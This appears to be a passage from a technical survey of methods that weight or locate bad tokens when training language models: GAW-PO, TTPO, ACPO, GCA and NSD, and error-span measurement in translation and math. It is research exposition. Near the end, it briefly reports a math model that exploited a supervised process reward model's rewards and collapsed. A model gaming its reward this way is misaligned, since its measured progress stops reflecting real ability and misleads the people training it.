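Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks, averaging three runs. GAW-PO averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for TIS-DPO. It scored highest on eight benchmarks but scored 3.5 points lower than DPO on a set of graduate-level science questions. GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

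A second experiment gave both methods the same learning rate and varied $\beta$, which limits drift from the reference copy. At the larger values of $\beta$, the two methods performed similarly. DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance when $\beta$ was lowered to 0.002. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, where it averaged 47.82, higher than DPO's average at any setting.

Dutulescu and colleagues ran controls at $\beta = 0.002$ to separate the effect of the choice of tokens from the effect of the smaller penalty. They also tried clustering the gradients from the chosen responses, so that each rejected token is compared with several average directions instead of one.

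| Weights on rejected tokens | Average | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, one average direction | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| Gradients, two clusters | 46.60 | 63.01 |
| Gradients, four clusters | 47.94 | 75.63 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Most of GAW-PO's resistance to collapse comes from the smaller penalty, since giving every token the same reduced weight kept the average at 45.73. Choosing the tokens by their gradients adds 2.1 points, or 1.0 without HumanEval+. The programming gain also depends on the number of clusters and almost disappears with two.

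### Wrong tokens that resemble good text

The negative token hidden reward and GAW-PO estimate how much penalizing a token would harm the good responses, but not how much it would help by removing an error. A wrong token can therefore go unpenalized if it resembles good text closely enough.

Suppose the task is again 17 × 6 + 5, and a wrong response begins "17 × 5". A correct response contains "17 × 6" and later "102 + 5". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose "5" and "6" are the only likely tokens at both places. After "17 ×", the model gives "6" a probability of 0.8 and "5" 0.2. After "102 +", it gives "5" 0.6 and "6" 0.4. The wrong "5" then gets two main contributions to its score:

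| Position in the correct response | Similarity of prediction errors | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| "6" after "17 ×" | −0.32 | Identical |
| "5" after "102 +" | +0.64 | Partly similar |

The total is positive if the inner product of the hidden states in the second row is more than half as large as in the first. If the total also exceeds the threshold, training reduces the penalty on the wrong digit. The score measures the conflict correctly, because a penalty on "5" after "17 ×" would make the correct "102 + 5" less likely, but the error still needs correcting.

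The risk is greater for methods that ignore context. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) reduces the DPO weight of tokens that closely match a token in the other response. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that the method compares the tokens' input vectors, which are the same wherever a token appears. A wrong "2" therefore counts as shared if the chosen response contains a "2" anywhere.

GAW-PO uses context, but taking the larger of two scores can also lower the weight on an error. Suppose "Sydney" conflicts strongly with its own chosen response (a scaled score of −0.8) but aligns slightly with the average chosen response (0.1). The method keeps the 0.1 and gives "Sydney" a weight of 0.48, instead of the 0.69 it would get from the first score alone. In the main version of GAW-PO, the comparison with the average chosen response determined the score for 21% of rejected tokens.

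The opposite mistake is also possible. A response may use an unusual but valid method and make an error only in the last line. If no correct response in the group uses that method, the valid steps can keep the full penalty because they don't resemble the steps in the correct responses.

Another way to protect good responses is to add a loss that acts on them directly, as Deng, Li and colleagues did for search agents. Wrong tokens keep their full penalty, so there is no need to choose which of them to spare. The effect depends on the loss's coefficient. In one model, a coefficient of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while 0.2 prevented it.

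### Whether protecting good responses is the right goal

Raising the probability of the correct responses in a group doesn't necessarily make a model better at finding correct answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Token Hidden Reward* by extending the score to the tokens of correct responses. Their method ignores tokens with little effect on the correct responses and changes the weights of the rest by 10% or 20%. A "protective" setting favors updates that make the sampled correct responses more likely, so it reduces the penalty on conflicting tokens in wrong responses. A "reverse" setting increases that penalty.

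| Measure | Model | GRPO | Protective | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, six tests | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.0 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.7 | 46.8 | 44.0 |
| One sampled answer, three tests | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.3 | 18.1 | 21.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.6 | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| At least one success in 256 answers, three tests | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.5 | 73.6 | 76.7 |
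| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.2 | 76.9 | 80.0 |

The protective setting was clearly better only with greedy decoding on the largest model. On the two smaller models, the reverse setting, which penalizes the conflicting tokens more, worked about as well. When the models sampled their answers, the reverse setting was better on every measure in the table. Deng, Ren and colleagues explain that it leaves more probability for correct answers missing from the group. Both settings also change the weights in correct responses, so the results don't isolate the effect of sparing tokens in wrong ones. But they are evidence against treating a smaller gain in the likelihood of known correct responses as harmful in itself.

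The tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, are mostly those where the model was uncertain. In *Token Hidden Reward*, the overlap between these tokens and the uncertain ones was often around 90%. When the model is confident of a token, the token's prediction error and score are both close to zero. Uncertainty is easier to compute and needs no correct responses for comparison, but it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether penalizing a token would hurt or help the correct responses.

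## Weights from the model's own confidence

The error locators that need the fewest extra resources use only the probabilities that the model, or a copy of it with a different prompt, assigns to the tokens of the model's response. Training already computes most of these probabilities, and the methods don't need annotators, a judge model or gradient-conflict scores.

Most of them start from entropy, which measures how undecided the model is at a position. With $\pi_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, it is

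$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_t(v)\log \pi_t(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.33 when two tokens split it 0.9 to 0.1, and 0.69 when they split it evenly. It depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that could come next, not on which one the model writes. If the model gives "102" a probability of 0.94 but writes "104", which had 0.02, the entropy is low even though the written token was improbable.

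CreditFilter gives more weight to the tokens where the model is least certain. Three other methods from 2026 instead focus the penalty in failed responses on confident tokens, though they define "confident" differently.

### Three definitions of a confident token

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, train a model on problems without an answer key. They sample 64 responses to each problem and treat the most common answer as correct. On one set of contest problems, this majority answer was wrong about 85% of the time. But even then, about 79% of the responses that disagreed with it were wrong too, so a penalty for disagreeing is usually deserved. Responses that agree with the majority train toward a copy of the model that has seen the majority answer. Those that disagree get GRPO's negative advantage, with no positive advantages elsewhere to offset it, so TTPO masks half of their tokens.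 It scores each token by

$$s_t = -\log p_t\,(1 - \hat H_t)$$

where $\hat H_t$ is the entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the response. Only the half with the highest scores gets the penalty. A token scores high if it was improbable at a position where the model was otherwise sure of itself.

*ACPO* (Xie, You and colleagues, 2026) bases each token's weight on the probability of the model's most likely token, $p_{\max}$, regardless of which token the model wrote. The coefficient is about $3(1-p_{\max})$ in a successful response and $3p_{\max}$ in a failed one. The factor of 3 arises because the weight depends on the model's parameters, so its gradient adds to the update. This works as intended when the model wrote its most likely token, which happened at 84% of positions. At the other positions, the added gradient can reverse the update, so ACPO holds the weight constant there and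 multiplies it by 3 instead.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) had already used a similar method, adjusting the advantages of high-probability tokens in failed responses. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole responses, penalizing a wrong one more if the model now gives it a higher probability than a reference copy of the model does.

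The third definition comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*. Their method, GCA, trains models that query a search engine before answering. If a search returned text containing the correct answer but the model still answered wrongly, GCA slightly reduces the penalty on the searches up to that point and increases it on later searches and on the answer. Within each part, a confidence score sets the size of the change. It depends mainly on the margin, which compares the written token with its three strongest competitors:

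$$\delta_t = \log p_t - \log\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{v \in \text{top 3 others}} \pi_t(v)\Big)$$

When GCA increases a penalty, it does so most for tokens with a high margin and low entropy. It caps every change at 10% of the original advantage.

### One failed response under each rule

Suppose a model must work out 17 × 6 + 5 and writes "17 × 6 = 104. Hmm, maybe add 5: 109." The only wrong step is "104", which the model wrote confidently before hesitating over the addition. The table leaves out punctuation and assumes that three other tokens share the remaining probability equally at every position. For GCA, it also assumes that the response is the final answer of a search agent that had found the right evidence.

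| Token | Probability | TTPO | ACPO coefficient | GCA penalty increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, ×, 6, = | 0.99 each | Spared | 2.97 | 10% |
| 104 (wrong) | 0.90 | Penalized | 2.70 | 7% |
| Hmm | 0.30 | Spared | 0.90 | 4% |
| maybe | 0.40 | Penalized | 1.20 | 4% |
| add | 0.50 | Penalized | 1.50 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.95 | Penalized | 2.85 | 10% |
| 109 | 0.97 | Penalized | 2.91 | 10% |

TTPO gives "104" its highest score, but it has to penalize half of the tokens, so it also penalizes four harmless ones. ACPO and GCA put their largest weights on the correct opening, "17 × 6 =", because the model's confidence is highest there.

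Confident tokens also move less than their coefficients suggest. All three methods use $\log p$, so the push is $1-p$ times the coefficient, and a token with probability 0.99 hardly moves even with a coefficient of 3. The next table shows the share of the total push on "104", first for the response above and then for a version in which "104" was a slip, with the model giving "102" a probability of 0.94 and "104" only 0.02.

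| Rule | "104" was the confident choice | "104" was a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | 5% | 34% |
| TTPO | 8% | 45% |
| ACPO | 10% | 53% |
| GCA | 5% | 34% |

When the model was confident in its mistake, all three rules put at most a tenth of the push on it and still put more than three quarters on the words it was unsure about. TTPO and ACPO help more when the mistake is a slip. GCA doesn't, because a slip has a very low margin, which reduces GCA's increase on "104" to about 5%.

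The rules also differ in how they treat harmless wording choices. ACPO's coefficient depends only on the text before the position, so the averaging argument for uniform penalties still applies. The weights in TTPO and GCA depend on which token the model wrote. If two interchangeable wordings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, TTPO is more likely to penalize the rare one, which makes the common one even more common, while GCA penalizes the common one slightly more, which brings their probabilities closer together.

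### Whether first errors are confident

ACPO is the only one of the three methods that has been checked against annotated errors, and the check covers only half of the reasoning behind it. Xie and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 60 contest problems and kept the eight problems with a usable mix of right and wrong answers. Two language models proposed the location of the first real mistake in each wrong response, and a person verified it. Xie and colleagues then paired each wrong response with each right response to the same problem. This gave 91 pairs, though many of them share responses.

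Entropy was similar in the right and wrong responses before the mistake, then rose in the wrong ones. This supports reducing the penalty on uncertain text late in a failed response, since the error may have caused much of that uncertainty. It doesn't show that the model was confident when it made the error, which would have to be true for ACPO to target the error.

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against assuming that first errors are usually confident. The study divided a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to contest problems into segments, and a language model marked the invalid segments, with human checks. Average entropy spiked in the segment where the reasoning first went wrong and stayed higher in the invalid segments that followed. Because the averages cover whole segments, a segment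 with high average entropy could still contain a wrong number that the model generated with confidence. *FoE* (2026) likewise found that errors that led to further errors were most likely where entropy and its variation were both high.

Low entropy is a poor sign of error. Based on two examples, *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that some confident tokens in wrong responses are overconfident mistakes, but most carry out routine steps. *REWIND* (2026) found that average entropy per token over whole responses was higher in wrong solutions to a set of math problems (0.37) than in right ones (0.18).

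Liu and colleagues measured the same pattern in search agents. Late in ordinary training, answers that were wrong despite good evidence had an average margin of 5.5, compared with 7.4 for correct answers backed by evidence. The tokens that scored highest for confidence in the wrong answers included single digits and word endings such as "wich". Liu and colleagues read these as confidently wrong years and names. But the model may have made its choice one token earlier and only been finishing the word, as with "guise" in "disguise". *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supports this reading. In all 16 models it tested, entropy at the first token of an answer helped predict whether the answer was wrong, and later tokens mostly completed a choice already made. On this reading, a penalty on the word ending would fall just after the token that determined the answer.

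Wang and colleagues give one worked example for TTPO, a geometry problem in which the model calls a horizontal side of a square vertical. The mask keeps the penalty on "which is vertical" and on "So, L =", which introduces the coordinates, but removes it from correct pieces such as "(s, s)". Wang and colleagues didn't compare the mask with annotated errors.

### What the rules add to the scores

Each method improved on its baseline, but selecting tokens in failed responses either explains little of the improvement or has an effect that can't be separated from the effect of the penalty's strength.

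Training with TTPO on the problems from three math contests, without their answers, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average on those contests from 38.0 to 45.2. An earlier method that rewards agreement with the majority reached 40.2. To test the mask, Wang and colleagues trained on a separate set of problems. The average on the same three contests was 44.3 with the mask and 41.6 without it.

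That comparison changes two things at once, because removing the mask also doubles the number of penalized tokens. The scores are sensitive to the penalty's strength. With the mask on, halving the penalty coefficient lowered the average to 41.2, and doubling it lowered the average to 39.9. Wang and colleagues chose the coefficient with the mask on, so it may have been wrong for the version without the mask. A random mask of the same size would have separated the effect of which tokens are penalized from the effect of how many. Their explanation of the result is also puzzling, because they credit the mask with stopping improbable tokens at low-entropy positions from dominating the update, but their formula selects exactly those tokens for the penalty.

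ACPO's ablation is more detailed. Its baseline, SAPO, is a variant of GRPO that clips more smoothly and gives every token in a response the same advantage. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, averaged over eight answers per problem.

| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform (SAPO) | 29.06 |
| Confidence weights in failed responses only | 27.65 |
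| Uncertainty weights in successful responses only | 28.58 |
| Both | 30.31 |
| Both, always held constant | 27.30 |
| Both, held constant only where the model wrote a less likely token (full ACPO) | 34.28 |

On its own, the rule for failed responses did worse than the uniform penalty. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of tokens, because the factor of 3 nearly triples the penalty on a confident token while leaving the rewards for successful responses unchanged. The version with constant weights avoids that imbalance by dividing credit between right and wrong responses in the same proportions as the full method, but it also fell short of the baseline. ACPO's gains seem to depend as much on how the weights change during an update as on which tokens they favor. Over six math and programming tests, the full method averaged 36.40 against SAPO's 33.49, and it was ahead by 3.6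 points on a second model.

GCA has the clearest test of a confidence score. Liu and colleagues replaced each token's score with the average for its part of the response, which keeps the size of the adjustment and removes the selection. They averaged three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on seven sets of factual questions:

| Training | Exact answers | Share of correct answers backed by retrieved evidence |
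|---|---|---|
| Same advantage for every token | 37.4% | 76.9% |
| GCA without token scores | 42.0% | 87.6% |
| GCA | 43.1% | 93.4% |

More than four fifths of the accuracy gain remained without the token scores. Separating useful searches from later ones mattered more, since merging them lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The token scores improved the use of evidence more than accuracy. They are also coarser than they look from the formula, because about half of the tokens in wrong answers score above the cap and get the same maximum increase.

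The cap helps keep training stable. In an early run by Liu and colleagues without a cap, the adjustment could be as large as the advantage. The model's average entropy rose from 0.67 to 6.6 within 145 steps, and then it collapsed. They attribute this to penalties on tokens that every response needs, such as those that call the search tool, because these penalties shifted probability to the rest of the vocabulary. Weak restraint on drift from the original model may also have contributed.

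### A contrast with deliberately bad reasoning

A single set of probabilities can't tell a confident mistake from a confident correct step. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, add a second set by asking the same model to reason badly. The method, NSD, needs no correct answers and no verdicts on responses:

1. The model in training solves a problem once.
2. It reads its own solution and writes a prompt that would lead a solver astray. The prompt begins "You are a student who" and describes a bad habit, such as skipping a particular check.
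3. A frozen copy of the original model rereads the solution twice, once after the plain problem and once with the bad prompt added. This gives two probabilities for each token, $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ and $p^{\text{neg}}_t$.
4. The difference sets the token's weight, called the gate:

$$G_t = \max\big(0,\; p^{\text{neg}}_t - p^{\text{ref}}_t\big)$$

The last step gives almost no weight to tokens that good and bad reasoning share. A careless student still writes "=" after "17 × 6", so the two probabilities nearly match and the gate is close to zero. The gate is exactly zero for tokens that the bad prompt makes less likely, probably including "Hmm", since a careless student seldom stops to doubt.

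The gate works best on errors the model was unsure of. If the bad prompt raises a wrong token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the gate is 0.3. But "104" already had a probability of 0.90, so its gate could be at most 0.1, even if the bad prompt raised that probability to 1.

NSD then applies a bounded version of the unlikelihood loss. It passes the ordinary loss through the logistic function, which simplifies to

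$$G_t\,\sigma\big(-\log(1-p_t)\big) = \frac{G_t}{2-p_t}$$

The ordinary loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, but its gradient on the token's logit is $p$, which never exceeds 1. Pei and colleagues derive this gradient in their appendix, with the gate as an extra factor. They nevertheless argue that the bound is necessary because the ordinary loss makes gradients explode on confident tokens such as punctuation. The table compares the two losses with the gate fully open.

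| Probability of the token | Unlikelihood loss | Its push | Bounded loss | Its push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The ordinary loss pushes hardest on the tokens least likely to be wrong, and a response can contain thousands of them. With the bounded loss, the push peaks at 1/8 when $p$ is 2/3 and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1. The gate already limits the push on these tokens to some extent. Since $p^{\text{neg}}_t$ can't exceed 1, the gate can't exceed $1 - p^{\text{ref}}_t$. At the start of training, when the model still equals its frozen copy, even the ordinary loss could therefore push a gated token by no more than $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4.

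A last term, with a coefficient of 0.01, is meant to keep the model close to the original. It acts as weak ordinary training on every sampled token, and its effect is strongest where the original model gave the token a high probability. Without this term, a 4-billion-parameter model drifted from the original and the gate stopped working at around step 120.

Pei and colleagues tested NSD on seven math benchmarks, with the models' long reasoning mode switched off. NSD raised the average score by 2.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 for one with 4 billion and 6.0 for one with 8 billion. Training toward a copy of the model that had seen the correct solution raised it by between 0.3 and 1.1 points. With the reasoning mode on, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points from NSD, more than half of which came from one benchmark.

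It is much less certain that the gate finds flawed reasoning. Pei and colleagues didn't train a version without the gate, but they compared its average weight on "style" tokens, such as punctuation, articles and connecting words, with its weight on "task" tokens, such as digits and operators. Style tokens still got 2.6 to 3.5 times the weight of task tokens. That is better than the 3.9 times that weighting by entropy would give, but the gate still does little to filter out harmless wording. The categories are rough, however, because words like "therefore" and "maybe" count as style but can mark a real decision.

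The bad-student prompts may not be needed either. In one variant, Pei and colleagues replaced them with an unrelated Wikipedia passage, and the results were competitive with the standard method. When they used the same loss as a token-level advantage in reinforcement learning, the unrelated passage did better at every size. The table shows average gains over the original model on four benchmarks.

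| Model size | Bad-student prompt | Irrelevant Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| 4 billion | +5.1 | +5.9 |
| 8 billion | +2.8 | +5.8 |

The gate may be picking out whatever the model writes more readily when distracted. It can't be picking out the flaw that a prompt describes, because a Wikipedia article contains no particular reasoning flaw. Or NSD may mainly teach the model to check its work. After standard NSD training, the 4-billion-parameter model used phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify" 7.5 times per response on three contest sets, up from 3.6.

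## How accurately the bad token can be found

Most developers judge an error locator by the scores of the model they train with it. A more direct test compares the errors it marks with the errors people mark. Such tests exist mainly for translation and math, and in both, the marks often differ. People also disagree with one another about where the errors are, so some of these differences aren't locator mistakes.

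### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of marked tokens that are really bad, and recall is the share of bad tokens that the locator marks. False marks lower precision, and missed errors lower recall:

$$P = \frac{\text{bad tokens marked}}{\text{all tokens marked}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{bad tokens marked}}{\text{all bad tokens}}$$

F1 combines them in a number that stays close to the lower of the two:

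$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", one of the seven tokens, "Sydney", is bad. A locator that marks "is Sydney" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. A uniform penalty in effect marks all seven tokens, so its recall is also 100%, but its precision is 14% and its F1 is 25%.

### Translation errors

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who developed Training with Annotations, tested whether a language model could replace their human annotators. They showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro several translations of a text with the errors marked by humans, then had it mark the errors in a new translation of the same text. Humans had also marked 14.34% of the characters it marked (precision), and it marked 28.76% of the characters humans had marked (recall), giving an F1 of 19.14.

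Gemini's score is very poor. In the translations that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 11% to 14% of tokens lay inside error spans. If the share was similar here, marking every character as an error would have given an F1 of about 20 to 24. This comparison slightly understates how well Gemini locates errors, because the score gives only half credit for a correct location with the wrong severity.

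Toxic language seems easier to locate, probably because the offending words are often recognizable on their own. A classifier for toxic spans from the same period scored about 66 on its test set.

WMT, a conference on machine translation, holds a yearly competition in marking translation errors. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs. The best system on average was GemSpanEval, a 27-billion-parameter model that Google had fine-tuned on earlier human marks. Its precision was 27.7%, its recall 10.9% and its F1 13.5. The organizers had chosen source texts that are hard to translate, so these scores don't show that error-marking systems had got worse since 2024.

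A second human annotator did much better. Lavie and colleagues report an average F1 of 47.5 for that annotator, although their figures for the 14 language pairs with a second annotator average only 40. Even 40 overstates how well people agree on where ordinary errors are, because translations in four of the pairs were often in the wrong dialect or script, mixed several languages or contained invented text, so annotators could mark whole passages. On the other ten pairs, the second annotator averaged 27 and GemSpanEval 10. The second annotator reached only 12 on both English to Japanese and English to Chinese.

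### How the measure changes the result

A system can mark a span that overlaps an error without matching it exactly, so researchers have to decide what counts as finding the error. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) tested several scoring rules in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* by making error-locating systems worse. When they lengthened every marked span, scores rose under a rule that accepts any overlap but were near zero under a rule that requires an exact match.

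They also deleted marks at random. This lowered scores when they pooled all the errors in the test set, but raised them when they scored each translation separately and averaged the results. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in their test sets had no errors, and a locator gets a perfect score on those by marking nothing. In the 2025 competition, a system that found only about 6% of the errors ranked last of 13 under pooled scoring and first under averaged scoring.

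Perrella and colleagues recommend matching each marked span $\hat s$ with at most one true error span $s$, giving partial credit for the overlap:

$$P(\hat s, s) = \frac{|\hat s \cap s|}{|\hat s|}, \qquad R(\hat s, s) = \frac{|\hat s \cap s|}{|s|}$$

This measure averages precision over all marked spans and recall over all true ones, counting unmatched spans as zero. A one-word error therefore counts as much as a wrong sentence. WMT (2026) chose this measure for its latest competition and gave major errors more weight.

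Scoring by characters or by spans can change whether a locator's main weakness appears to be precision or recall. In the 2025 competition, the AIP system marked errors in English-to-Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese translations. Measured in characters, its precision was 5% and 8%, respectively, and its recall was 26% and 42%. Measured in spans, its precision averaged 35% and its recall 10%. A few very long marks would explain this, because each contains many characters but counts as only one span. If a loss penalizes every marked token separately, the character-based measure better indicates how much harmless text it will penalize.

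Perrella and colleagues used their recommended measure to compare language models with human annotators on older test sets, where three people had marked each translation. They treated one person's marks as the truth and scored the other two people and the models against them. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Test set | Two human annotators | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 43.6 and 41.3 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
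| English to Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| English to German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 | 39.8 |

The two models came close to the human scores on two of the four sets but fell clearly short on English to German. An F1 of 40 can therefore be near the best score that one person's marks allow, so a model's score means little without a human score on the same text. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

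Human marks are also incomplete. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares the marks from an ordinary WMT evaluation with those that highly skilled professional translators made in a more careful process. The translators found 90% of the errors marked in the WMT evaluation, but the WMT marks included only 21% of the errors the translators found. If a locator finds an error that the WMT annotators missed, it is scored as a false positive, so the locator's real precision may be higher than its measured precision.

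However, its real recall may be lower. Two automatic systems covered 81% to 85% of the errors marked in the WMT data, but only 33% to 44% of those the careful annotators found. Marking more text tends to raise coverage, so these figures don't show that every extra mark was justified.

### The first mistake in a math solution

Methods that cut a failed response at its first mistake need to find only that mistake, which should be easier than finding every error. Han and colleagues tested the three teachers for Cliff on 50 failed math solutions. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, following the same instructions as the teachers. The table shows how often a teacher's choice was within one sentence of the human's.

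| Teacher | With its own solution | With a correct solution | With a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest teacher | 82% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemma3-27B | 39% | 52% | 44% |

Han and colleagues conclude that a correct reference solution helps models locate the bad token, but only Gemma located it more often with one. The other two models did worse than with their own solutions, one slightly and one clearly, even though those solutions weren't always right. With 50 responses, each response counts for 2 percentage points, so chance could explain much of these differences.

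The damage from a wrong reference solution is clearer. The strongest teacher dropped from 82% to 73% and Qwen from 68% to 42%. Gemma's share was higher than with its own solution, but its average distance from the human choice grew from 4.5 to 5.6 sentences. A wrong reference also made the teachers worse at judging whether a response was correct. On a balanced set of 100 responses, Gemma judged 51 correctly, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 86 with its own solution. Cliff avoids wrong references by checking the teacher's answer first.

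When a teacher's choice is more than one sentence away from the human's, it can be many sentences away. Qwen's choices were 3.0 sentences away on average when it used its own solution. If 68% of them were at most one sentence away, the other 32% must have averaged at least seven.

### ProcessBench and training without labels

ProcessBench is a larger test of the same skill. It contains solutions by various language models to problems from four math collections, ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad problems. Each solution has a label that identifies its first wrong step or marks it as having no errors. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions where the model picks exactly the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The F1 used in translation combines different quantities. A model that finds the first wrong step in 40%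 of the flawed solutions and accepts 90% of the correct ones scores 55, while a model that accepts every solution scores 0.

Process reward models usually learn this from solutions that people have labeled step by step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one without step labels or correct answers. Their method, uPRM, starts from what an ordinary language model already predicts:

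1. Insert a plus sign after every step before a candidate mistake and a minus sign after the candidate itself.
2. Read off the probability that a language model gives to each of these signs.
3. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities to score the candidate.
4. Train a process reward model to choose locations with high scores.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first, 0.2 after the second and 0.3 after the third. The probability that the first mistake is at step two is then $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The probability is 0.10 for step one, 0.13 for step three and 0.05 for no mistake.

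Gadetsky and colleagues put several marked solutions into one prompt during training, because language models often judge more reliably when they see several cases together. But this could make the score very high when the marks placed every solution's mistake at the same step number, regardless of where the real mistakes were, so they had to add a correction. The table compares the trained model with the original language model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, scoring each solution alone.

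| Problems | Original model | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH (competition) | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The uPRM paper credits the gains to scoring solutions together, but only uPRM had any training on the task, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of joint scoring from that of training. The paper also acknowledges that uPRM may trail the best supervised models on ProcessBench. uPRM's accuracy drops on harder problems, which produce many of the failed responses that a locator has to mark.

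Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a process reward model can be useful without locating errors perfectly. When their model, uPRM, picked the best of eight solutions, the average accuracy on three math tests was 60.1%, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for supervised models. But they ranked each solution by the score of its last step, so this tests how well uPRM scores a whole solution more than how well it locates the first mistake.

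A 7-billion-parameter math model completed reinforcement learning with uPRM's step scores as rewards. When a supervised model trained on the same solutions supplied the rewards instead, the math model learned to exploit them and collapsed within 50 training steps. This suggests that uPRM is harder to exploit, which is different from being accurate at finding errors.

### Disagreements that aren't mistakes

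Even careful annotators can disagree about where a mistake starts. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 + 5 by writing "17 × 6 is about 100. Adding 5 gives 105." One annotator might mark the rounding as the mistake, while another might accept it as a rough first step and mark the second sentence for not correcting it. Han and colleagues attribute some of the distance between teachers and experts to this kind of ambiguity.

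People also disagree about how much text belongs to an error. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a translation has "a story about" a blessing where it should have "an example of" one. An annotator marks all three words, but "a" and "about" are reasonable given the words before them. Measured in characters, a locator that marks only "story" gets 100% precision but 38% recall, for an F1 of 56%. Its mark may still be a better guide than the annotator's to which token to penalize.

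Omissions have no tokens to mark, so WMT's 2026 competition has a separate field for them. In that field, a system reports only whether something is missing and how serious the omission is.

Other errors involve more than one place in the text. A translation might render the same name in two different ways, and changing either one would fix the inconsistency. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that looks for such errors but leaves them out of its list of spans if they have no single position. A token mask is also hard to assign for these errors, since each version of the name may be fine on its own.

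### The cost of measuring one token

Besides human labels, another possible standard is how much a piece of text changes the chance of success. A developer can estimate this by having the model finish the response many times from just before the text and many times from just after it, then subtracting the first success rate from the second. He and Li (2026) argue in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* that this takes far less compute for whole reasoning steps than for tokens.

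Their argument rests on how many continuations it takes to tell whether an effect is good or bad. If the true difference in success rates is $\Delta$ and the acceptable chance of getting its sign wrong is $\alpha$, then it is enough to sample

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

continuations from each of the two points. Halving the effect quadruples the number. Suppose a step of ten tokens lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and $\alpha$ is 5%. For the whole step, 185 continuations from each point are enough. If the ten tokens share the effect equally, each lowers the chance by 2 points, and the number rises to about 18,400. There are also ten times as many effects to measure, so the total cost is a thousand times higher. In general, for steps of $m$ tokens, the cost grows by $m^2$ for each measurement and by $m^3$ for the whole response.

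The penalty is this large only when the effect is spread across many tokens. If one wrong digit causes the whole drop, its effect is as large as the step's and takes no more continuations to detect. Real solutions probably fall between these two cases, since CreditFilter (Zhao et al.) found that a minority of tokens had most, but not all, of the effect.

Token effects also depend on how the model splits words into tokens. He and Li give the example of "indivisible", which can be split in several ways. The credit each piece receives can change with the split, but the total stays the same. A disagreement about which piece of a word is at fault may therefore come more from the tokenizer than from the error.

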